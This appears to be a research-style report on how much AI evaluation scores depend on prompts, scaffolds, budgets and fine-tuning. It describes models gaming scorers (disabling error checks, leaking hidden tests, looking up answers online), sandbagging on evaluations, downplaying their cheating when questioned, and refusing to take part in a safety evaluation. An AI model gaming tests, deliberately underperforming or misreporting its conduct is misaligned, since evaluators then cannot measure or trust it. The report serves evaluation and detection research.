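Elicitation is hard to preregister because nobody knows beforehand which prompts and tools will work. Before starting, the team in the example could still register the 50 test tasks, the definitions of the three kinds of failure, the decision to rerun spurious failures instead of counting them as passes, and the threshold of one half. After tuning, but before opening the test set, it could register the finished prompts and scaffold and its decision on each type of tradeoff.

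## How much does the result depend on elicitation effort?

Suppose a team's model passed 44% of a set of security tasks. With another month of work on the prompts and scaffold, it might have passed 60%, or still 44%, and you can't tell which from the score alone.

A success is stronger evidence about a model's abilities than a failure. If a model breaks into a server, and the team has ruled out luck and leaked answers, the model can do it under those conditions. A model that fails might still have succeeded with a different prompt, a better tool or a longer run.

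Write $s(e)$ for the model's success rate under an elicitation method $e$, meaning a particular combination of prompt, tools, budget and training. The evaluators try a set of methods $T$. The people they are worried about could use a larger set $E$ that includes $T$. Then

$$\max_{e \in T} s(e) \leq \max_{e \in E} s(e)$$

because the best method in part of a set can't beat the best method in the whole set. The evaluators' score is therefore a lower bound on what those people could reach, and the difference between the two sides is the elicitation gap.

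A measured score is usually a lower bound on what users can get from a model, but it can be too high. If a team tries twenty prompts on the same tasks and reports the best result, that result may overstate what the model can do because it partly reflects luck. This is one reason to keep a separate test set. Evaluators may also have something that users lack, such as a version of the model without safeguards.

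AISI tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, failed to complete a range called Cooling Tower, which focuses on attacks on the computers that run industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at industrial attacks. A newer version of the model later completed both of AISI's ranges. That doesn't prove that the first version could have completed them, but it does show that the failure wasn't a lasting limit for the model.

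### Prompts

Prompts are the easiest thing to change, and a prompt that helps one model can hurt its successor. Khan (2025) tested this in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. One prompt just asked the model to think step by step. Another added strict rules, such as using only the numbers in the problem and no outside common sense.

The rules helped GPT-4o, which got 97 of 100 problems right with them and 93 without. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests don't turn up. Without the rules, GPT-4o counted the no-shows twice by reducing the guest list by a quarter and then multiplying by 0.75. The rules prevented this mistake. GPT-5 did worse with the rules because they made it read some problems too literally. On 1,317 problems, it scored 94.0% with the rules and 96.4% when told to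 think step by step.

The GPT-4o result depends on four problems, and four differences would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. The GPT-5 result depends on a net difference of 31 problems and is harder to attribute to chance. But Khan ran each problem only once, and labels the GPT-5 version with a date ten months before that model's release, so it is unclear which model was tested. The scoring program also at first took the last number in each reply as the answer. This misread about 15% of replies and affected more answers than any change of prompt did.

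### Tools and scaffold: the GAIA study

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, measured how much the scaffold matters by running five models on the same questions with three scaffolds. Starace registered the plan and four predictions in advance. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The study used 53 questions at Level 1 and 86 harder ones at Level 2, with three attempts at each.

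The first scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In the second, planner-actor-rater, the model plans, carries out the plan, then judges the answer and can send it back for more work. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without using any tools, then carries it out in response to a fresh prompt.

Partway through the tests, Anthropic's service began returning an error code that its own published software could not read. This spoiled 314 runs of Claude models, all with one of the two planning scaffolds. The accuracies below exclude those runs. The last two columns give the gap between the best and worst scaffold, first without the spoiled runs and then with them counted as failures.

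| | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap | Gap, spoiled runs as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 1** | | | | | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 48% | 23% | 25 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 79% | 79% | 13 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83% | 81% | 84% | 3 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79% | 83% | 84% | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 84% | 85% | 4 | 4 |
| **Level 2** | | | | | |
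| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 | 6 |

(Gaps are in percentage points; rounding explains the two that look a point off.)

The largest difference is 28 points, for Opus 4.7 at Level 2. It falls to 14 if the spoiled runs count as failures. The fault occurred when the software had trimmed earlier web pages from a run's history, so the spoiled runs were probably long ones on harder questions. If so, the true gap is between 14 and 28 points.

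Part of the difference may also come from the tools. Starace left the ReAct scaffold as published, with a web browser but no text editor, while the other two had a search tool and an editor. No scaffold was best for every model. The clean comparison is between the two planning scaffolds, which had the same tools. Opus did about equally well with both. Haiku, the smallest model, did less than half as well when it had to carry out a plan in one pass, but Gemini did 11 points better that way at Level 2.

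Starace predicted a gap of at least 10 points for some model at Level 1, and Haiku's was more than twice that. Starace also expected the most capable models to depend least on the scaffold, but Opus gained more from planning at Level 2 than any other model. The planner-actor-rater design was expected to beat ReAct on the harder questions, but it clearly did so only for Claude models. Planning first helped no more with questions about attached files than with other questions, though only 16 questions had suitable files.

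At Level 2, the models called tools 22 times per attempt with ReAct, 9 times with planner-actor-rater and 6 times with planner-then-executor. When a tool call went wrong, they still reached the right answer in 38% of attempts with ReAct, 57% with planner-actor-rater and 51% with planner-then-executor. A rater may catch such errors, or a written plan may help the model continue despite them, but Starace did not test either explanation. A correct answer at Level 2 cost $0.23 from Gemini with planner-then-executor, the most accurate combination, and $1.20 from Sonnet with planner-actor-rater.

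Starace's study is a preprint by one independent researcher, and the answers to its questions are public, so models may have memorised some. Starace also left written reasoning off for every model, although the registered plan had it on. A scaffold that makes a model write a plan may help less when the model already reasons before acting. However, the size of the effect is not unusual. Starace cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with more.

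### One model, two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores higher if it uses fewer actions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

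The model played the same games with a different memory setup. OpenAI had identified the memory problem in July while investigating poor results from an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long history. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

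OpenAI sells the service that provides these settings and recommends that evaluators use them, so it has an interest in the result. But ARC Prize, which designed the test, then found a large effect itself with GPT-6 Astra, at every level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
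| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The better run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The model did better with no reasoning effort when its reasoning was preserved than with maximum effort when its reasoning was not preserved.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, so ARC Prize uses it to compare models. The Provider Adapter lets a model use the features its developer built for it, so GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter is the better lower bound on what it can do. Comparing a score from one setup with a score from the other is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which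 is still a very large improvement.

### Scaffolds that add nothing, and scaffolds that do the work

More elaborate scaffolds do not always help. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. METR resampled its results many times and counted how often each tool came out ahead. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. GPT-5 did better with Codex than with Triframe, a METR scaffold that compares several possible actions before each step, in only 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

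METR suggests that the companies' tools are designed for work that a person checks in on, unlike its tests. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering to do more if the user wanted, though there was no user. Opus 4.5 once followed a four-step plan to the end, noticed that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR had done little to adapt either tool to its tests, and it thinks that prompting the models not to give up early might help moderately.

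Some scaffolds raise the score so much that it becomes unclear whose ability it measures. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had other AI models, most of them stronger, write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini. The tests were four sets of questions about what people in a story believe, want or know about each other's beliefs. The models writing the scaffolds saw 195 sample questions with answers, and the researchers tested each scaffold on the full set of 3,900. The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 49% to 91%.

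Most of the gain came from ordinary program code that handled reasoning the small model did unreliably, identified the type of question, and forced answers into the right format. On one of the four sets, the builders found that fixed rules were enough to answer the questions. The 91% therefore overstates what GPT-5.4-mini can do alone. The combined system may be the right thing to measure when assessing a product or a threat, as long as the users in question could build or obtain the scaffold. The evaluator should then report the score as a lower bound on what that system can do.

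### Inference budget

With more tokens, an agent can work longer, check its work and try something else after a failure. An agent that loses track of its progress can't use the extra tokens. Agents often used to do this, and AISI found that a larger token budget mostly made runs more expensive. METR (2024) likewise reported that the scores of its GPT-4 agents had levelled off by 500,000 tokens per task.

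This has changed since November 2025, at least in computer security. Working with Irregular, an AI security company, AISI found that recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times the budgets evaluators typically allow, and solved some tasks for the first time. Mythos Preview's results on the cyber ranges were still improving when AISI stopped it at 100 million tokens.

Other kinds of work show the same pattern. When AISI raised the token limit from 1 million to 10 million, performance rose by about 25% on two sets of software tasks, TerminalBench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult maths and academic questions, performance rose by about 22% with up to 5 million tokens. Performance on TerminalBench was still improving at ten times the token budget that public evaluations typically report.

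The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones. A fixed limit can therefore hide some of the progress from one model to the next, as well as lower each score. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that models' 80% time horizon on security tasks had doubled every 4.7 months. That estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and the trend might well be steeper with a higher one. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that AISI now advises reading any cyber risk result together with the computing budget behind it.

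The gain from elicitation effort depends on the model and the tasks. In its Claude Code comparison, METR worried that Opus 4.5 was running out of tokens and raised the model's limit from 8 million to 32 million. The preliminary time horizon barely changed.

### Repeated attempts

An evaluator can also spend the budget on many separate attempts. The chance of at least one success grows with each attempt, and similar arithmetic limits what a series of failures can show. If a model fails a task in all $n$ independent attempts, the highest success rate still compatible with this at 95% confidence is

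$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which is close to $3/n$ when $n$ is large. Six failures leave room for a success rate of 39%, ten for 26%, and a hundred for 3%. A low rate can still matter to someone with enough tries. At 0.3%, a person who makes a thousand attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and it would take about a thousand failures in testing to rule that rate out. Even then, the evaluator would have ruled it out for only one prompt and scaffold. If a tool was broken in all thousand runs, they give no information about how the model would do with a working one.

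Some scaffolds have the model generate several options at each step. In METR's most elaborate GPT-4 agent, the model wrote eight possible actions at a time, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings of earlier actions, chose one. This helps only if the second model can distinguish good actions from bad ones. Together, the selection step, better tools and revised prompts raised the success rate by 8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

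### Fine-tuning

After its initial training on text, a model tends to continue a document instead of following an instruction, so it may never attempt a task even if it has the required knowledge. Further training can change that, and it had by far the largest effect in METR's 2024 study.

METR gave GPT-4 agents 195 tasks in programming, computer administration, research questions and similar work. With the same simple scaffold, the original GPT-4 passed 5% of them and the version OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, passed 30%. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent produced a gain of about the same size. METR's own improvements raised the pass rate further, to 38%. Two widely available agent programs, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model, so a careless choice of scaffold could easily have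 lowered the pass rate by more than METR's improvements raised it.

METR may have overstated the differences by spending only a day or two on prompts for the original model and by favouring tasks that its agents could sometimes do. But it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and someone with the model's full weights might have achieved more.

Researchers have also expressed such gains in terms of training compute. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* describes the *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a developer would have to multiply a model's training compute to get the same improvement. If giving a model a web browser helps as much as training it with ten times the compute, the gain is 10. Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that enhancements made after training can produce gains of 5 to 20. That estimate is mainly of historical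 interest because it predates models trained to reason at length before answering.

METR concluded tentatively that a model is hard to improve dramatically once its developer has trained it well to act as an agent. Its later null result with Claude Code and Codex fits that conclusion, but the 37-point difference on ARC-AGI-3 does not seem to. Perhaps the large gains came from removing an obstacle, such as a harness that erased the model's reasoning or a token limit that ended its work early. Refining a setup that already worked gained much less. This pattern comes from only a handful of studies, and Qian's scaffolds are an exception. Evaluators may also miss such an obstacle in their own setup, since ARC Prize chose its plain harness deliberately and the problem was not obvious.

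### Weak elicitation in published research

Developers and government institutes at least try to get good performance out of a model, but many academic papers test a model that was already out of date and don't report the settings used. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, first published in May 2026 and revised in September) measured how common this is. From a search of papers dated January 2022 to April 2026, a language model picked out 18,574 that tested named models in medicine, law, programming, education, science and other fields. The audit compares the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available when its researchers ran their tests. It scores models on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests and gives GPT-5 a score of 150.

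The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. Even in 2025, the best model in about 9% of the papers was GPT-3.5 or older.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Most papers don't state when the tests were run, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. Other assumptions, from no delay to a full year, give median gaps between 14.8 and 3.8 points. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score, the median gap was 3.5 points.

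The papers reported elicitation poorly. Of the full texts on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether it was on, and of those on models that could use tools, only 5.6% stated whether the model had access to any. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the model tested, so a reader may believe that AI can't do something when one older model failed at it without tools.

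Several small handicaps can combine into a large one. If nine independent handicaps each leave a model with 90% of its performance, it keeps only $0.9^9$, or 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with a chain of nine downgrades that takes a model from 80.8% to 9.9% on SWE-Bench Verified. But they measured only three of the steps directly, and each of those also switched to an older model, so the chain doesn't show how large such losses are.

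A conclusion reached by testing an old model may still hold for a new one, and the audit did not rerun any of the experiments. The results also did not support the audit's prediction that papers with negative conclusions would test models further behind the best available. The difference was small, in the opposite direction and not statistically significant.

### Allowing for what the evaluators missed

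One remedy is for the developer to leave a safety margin by acting before the measured score reaches the dangerous level. METR recommends a margin that covers improvements made by the developer before the next evaluation and by outsiders who might steal the model.

Choosing the size of this margin is difficult. Suppose a developer must strengthen its safeguards once a model could pass half of a set of tasks. If the developer allows for the 8 points that METR's own improvements added in 2024, it has to act when the model scores 42%. If it allows for the 28-point scaffold gap that Starace found, it has to act at 22%, and with the 37-point difference on ARC-AGI-3, at 13%. All three figures come from other models and other tasks, and nobody has shown which, if any, applies to this developer's model and tasks.

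A second team can look for what the first one missed. OpenAI's engineers did roughly this with ARC-AGI-3 when they read the transcripts of someone else's test and found a harness problem that had lowered their model's score by about two thirds. METR searched in a similar way when it tried Claude Code and Codex, and found nothing. Both results are informative, but a second team with the same tools and assumptions as the first will tend to miss the same things. A few evaluators with a few weeks can't match the effort of everyone who will use the model after release, so it helps to give evaluators advantages over later users, such as a model without refusal training or the right to fine-tune it. Trying even one alternative scaffold, as Starace recommends, can reveal that a score depends heavily on the original one.

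Evaluators can also retest a model after its release, since prompts and scaffolds keep improving and budgets keep growing. METR expects to keep comparing its scaffolds with the developers' tools as new models appear. Retesting can't affect the release, but it can show that a developer needs stronger safeguards or that its margin was too small. If someone has published or stolen the model's weights by then, the developer can't take them back.

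None of this establishes when an evaluator should stop working on elicitation. AISI has published a tool called optstop, which continues a test where the results are uncertain and stops it once the estimates are precise or stable enough. That saves money, but it only helps the team judge how accurate the score is under the conditions it chose. A very precise measurement of GPT-6 Astra with the Standard harness would still have been near 62.7%.

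A score that levels off as one setting is raised may still be far below the model's maximum. With the Standard harness, moving from medium to high reasoning effort added 16 points, the next step added 4.5, and the last 3.4. Changing a different setting took the score to nearly 100%, though an evaluator could reasonably have guessed from the reasoning-effort results that the limit was around 65%. To prove that a score is the maximum, an evaluator would have to rule out every other combination of prompts, tools, budgets and training, including methods that nobody has invented yet.

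## When does a task result mislead?

More elicitation cannot correct a score that is too high because the model copied its answers, or too low because the marking program rejected correct ones. Evaluators look for these two kinds of error in different places.

| Error | Effect on the score | How evaluators look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised or copied answers | Too high | See whether the model can recite the solution; search transcripts for lookups |
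| Lucky guesses | Too high | Compare the score with what guessing would produce |
| Cheating the scorer | Too high | Read the commands the model ran |
| Tests that check too little | Too high | Have experts compare the tests with the task |
| Tests that reject correct work | Too low | Have experts examine the tasks that models keep failing |
| Refusals | Too low | Count them, and test a version without safeguards |
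| Sandbagging | Too low | Fine-tune the model on correct answers, though this is not reliable |

A model is *sandbagging* when it deliberately underperforms on an evaluation. It is the hardest of these errors to detect, because a model that hides an ability can produce much the same transcript as one that lacks it.

### Answers the model already had

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from faults that programmers reported in 12 public software projects and later fixed. The fixes are public, so a model may have been trained on them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check for this. GPT-5 questioned three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each task for up to 15 turns, and another model judged how much each reply revealed. All three could repeat the original fix or exact details of the task description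 for some tasks. Gemini could do so when given only a task's identifier.

Asking worked well here because OpenAI could compare the replies with the real fix. It couldn't have checked the answer to "Have you seen this task before?" in the same way. But a model might remember enough to help it solve a task even if it can't recite the solution.

On this 500-task benchmark, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which release had introduced the setting. The 31 tasks are worth about six points, as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

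An agent can also find the answer during the test, even if it was not in the training data. NIST searched its old transcripts and found that GPT-5 (three times) and o3 (once) had solved capture-the-flag tasks by finding the flag or a walkthrough online. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the software and read how somebody had fixed the bug. New tasks do not prevent this if the answer is on the internet or in the test environment. In one case, NIST had left a flag in a configuration file that agents could open.

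### Lucky guesses

Guessing is the easiest of these errors to correct. If a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest with a chance $g$ of being right, its score is $s = k + (1-k)g$, and so

$$k = \frac{s - g}{1 - g}$$

If a model guesses blindly whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 40% on questions with four options corresponds to knowing about 20% of the answers. A model that can rule out two of the options will guess correctly more often than one that guesses blindly.

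Flags are much harder to guess. NIST found that all 14 models it checked tried to guess a flag on at least one of 40 tasks, but no guess was correct.

### Cheating the scorer

A task result can mislead because the scoring program checks something simpler than what the evaluator wants to know. In SWE-bench, the evaluator wants to know whether the model repaired a software fault, but the program only checks whether certain tests pass. NIST found five SWE-bench tasks in which OpenAI's o4-mini passed the tests without properly repairing the fault. In one, it disabled the check that was reporting the error. On another benchmark, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular flaw to make a server unresponsive. It flooded the server with random data instead, and the scorer counted this as a success.

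How often models cheat depends heavily on the task. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found no cheating on a set of competition mathematics problems, but flagged most runs for cheating on a test of using software functions. The method also varied by model. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 mostly cheated by looking at which test items had failed and writing training examples to cover them. The GPT models cheated rarely, usually by rerunning the same recipe until they got a lucky result.

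Published cheating rates are hard to compare because researchers count different things. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, counts attempts even if the software blocked them or the model later undid them. NIST reports successful and unsuccessful cheating separately. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends that any report of cheating state what counts as a case, how many runs there were, whether the model could see the scoring code, and whether the behaviour continues once the loophole is closed. It also cites a comparison in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scorer in 0.6% of cases and a version with further reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. This suggests training by reward can encourage cheating, though the comparison covers only one family of models.

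NIST looks for cheating in large numbers of transcripts by giving AI reviewers a list of known ways to cheat on each benchmark, with examples and a category for anything else. People then confirm the successful cases. *OWE-Bench* judges a run by the commands the model executed and never requires an admission of cheating in the model's written reasoning, because models differ widely in how much of their reasoning they reveal.

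Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated works poorly. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating by all five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models it had tested. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when AISI asked the models about their behaviour, they called it wrong less than half the time. AISI reviews transcripts by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in its published results. Nobody can fully verify this, and AISI notes that more capable models might try harder to hide what they do.

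### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours or more than 270

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold (METR, 2026). In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

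| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can measure |

The three treatments differ in what they assume the model would have done if it had not cheated. Suppose that a model succeeds honestly in a share $s$ of its runs and cheats in a share $c$. Without cheating, its success rate would have been somewhere between $s$ and $s + c$. Dropping the cheating runs gives

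$$\frac{s}{1-c}$$

If a model succeeds honestly in 40 runs, fails honestly in 30 and cheats in 30, its success rate is 40% when cheating counts as failure, 70% when it counts as success, and 57% when the cheating runs are excluded. The 57% figure is right only if the model, without cheating, would have succeeded as often in the excluded runs as in the others. If models cheat mostly when they are stuck, 57% is too high.

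METR's results spread out much further than this because cheating affected the tasks that mattered most, the long ones that show where a strong model starts to fail. Dropping the runs with cheating left no data for several of these tasks. In the example, 40% is a safe lower limit only if the evaluators have caught all the cheating.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions affect how often models cheat, so different wording might have given a more usable result.

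### Faulty tasks

A model that does the work correctly can still fail if the tests are wrong. OpenAI audited the 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. OpenAI found material faults in 59.4% of these problems.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the task description, so a solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that was not part of the described task. One description covered a single fault in a mathematics library, but the tests checked the repair of three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

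The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked out because its model found them hard, not to the whole benchmark. The faulty ones number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, and the best models were already at 80.9%. Most of the apparent room for improvement was therefore in tasks that a model could hardly pass without guessing or remembering the answer.

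OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of them broken, and a separate review by software engineers found 249.

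This audit began with all the tasks, not only those a model had failed, and found that some tests were too strict while others checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. The agent-assisted review classed 4.1% of the benchmark's tests as too lax, and the engineers classed 9.4% that way. The best pass rate was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. By the lower count of broken tasks, 531 were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Lax tests could explain some of those passes, and copied solutions could explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

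Faulty tasks can also make a model look more overconfident than it is. Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 forecast a success rate of 64% but scored 27%. If 30 of the tasks were broken, and Claude had solved all 30 correctly but failed the tests, its real success rate would have been 57%. That is an extreme assumption, but it shows that bad tests could account for a good part of Claude's measured overconfidence. They could not account for Gemini's, since its forecast was 77 points too high.

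### Refusals

A refusal is easier to spot than a faulty test, but it doesn't show what the model would have done if it had agreed to the task. In April 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* reported on whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. AISI confirmed no cases of sabotage, but two Claude models frequently refused to take part.

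AISI runs its cyber tests with some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report*, and OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final one. But removing refusals does not remove sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) took two models that were hiding abilities and trained them to stop refusing, and neither got better at the tasks.

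### Can evaluators find a hidden ability?

A developer can make a model underperform, either on purpose to pass a safety test or by accident, for example through a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge. Researchers study this problem with password-locked models, which show their full ability only when the prompt contains a password. They use the password to measure exactly how much ability is hidden, then see how much of it they can recover without the password.

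In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of recovering a hidden ability from ordinary password-locked models and from models with a lock designed to resist elicitation. On multiple-choice questions, better prompts recovered the ability from both, but steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked against the harder lock. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the access to do it.

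Taylor and colleagues made the problem more realistic by not telling the evaluators which models were hiding something. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. It gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the other team. The second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 hours when it could also train the models.

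| Model | What it really did | Suspicion before training was allowed | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on security tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Nothing, but had odd habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Nothing, but had odd habits | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Nothing | 95% | 95% |

The evaluators classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. The rules rewarded confident accusations, which may have pushed the percentages up. In the first phase, the evaluators said they were confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy, and its wrong answers looked like the honest mistakes of a weaker model. Classifiers trained to detect deception in a model's internal activity flagged Cedar, but they also reacted to harmless double negatives, so the team did not trust the classifiers.

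Innocent models drew suspicion for several reasons. An AI agent that read Baobab's transcripts found the model's score of 49.9% suspicious because it was so close to half. The first team had padded Yew, a small, weak model, to look larger, so the evaluators expected it to do better and suspected it when it didn't.

Training worked much better than any other method. The evaluators fine-tuned a model on one correct solution from a task and checked whether its score on the rest went up. This raised Cedar's scores above what the password could unlock. The evaluators ran out of time to try it on Oak's security tasks, but when it was tried after the game, Oak's score on them rose by about 35 points. The password raised that score by only 13 points, so most of the gain from training was probably not hidden ability. Baobab, which was hiding nothing, also gained 10 points on difficult science questions.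 A large gain from training can therefore mean either that the model was sandbagging or that training improved an honest model, and the evaluators could not always tell which.

### Reaching inside the model

In August 2026, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, reported that steering can work after all if it sets part of the model's internal activity to a specific value. While a model runs, each layer produces a list of numbers $h$. The researchers compared these lists when the model was answering honestly and when it was underperforming, and found the direction $v$ in which the averages differed. They then replaced the activity in that direction with its honest value $t^\star$:

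$$h \rightarrow h - (h^\top v)\,v + t^\star v$$

The middle term removes the model's existing value in that direction, and the last term adds the honest value. Earlier steering added a fixed amount, which may not move the activity far enough. In one model, accuracy stayed low until the value passed a threshold, then jumped.

Le and colleagues measured how much of the difference between the locked and unlocked scores they got back:

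$$\frac{\text{score after the change} - \text{locked score}}{\text{unlocked score} - \text{locked score}}$$

The method recovered 94% to 101% of performance on school science questions in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, while fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. On programming tasks, the method recovered 92% to 105% in three models specialised in programming, but only 39% in a general model.

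The method failed on the harder type of lock from *The Elicitation Game*. On the researchers' own copy of a model with this lock, the score ended slightly below where it had started. On a model released with *The Elicitation Game*, the method seemed to recover 89% when the researchers looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the real recovery was 35%.

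The method also needs a few examples of the model behaving honestly. The researchers could get these with the password, which an evaluator with a new model doesn't have. The examples can come from a different subject than the dangerous one, but they must involve the same kind of lock. Examples from school science unlocked about 90% of the hidden knowledge about hazardous topics. Without the password, the method recovered only about 28%.

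Fine-tuning is not always reliable either. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, fine-tuned two password-locked models from *The Elicitation Game* and got accuracies of only 28% and 18%. Putting five worked examples in the prompt instead gave 58% and 51%. The training examples may have been the problem, because they came from MMLU and the locks were built on a different set of questions. Taylor and colleagues found that training on one task did not reliably unlock another.

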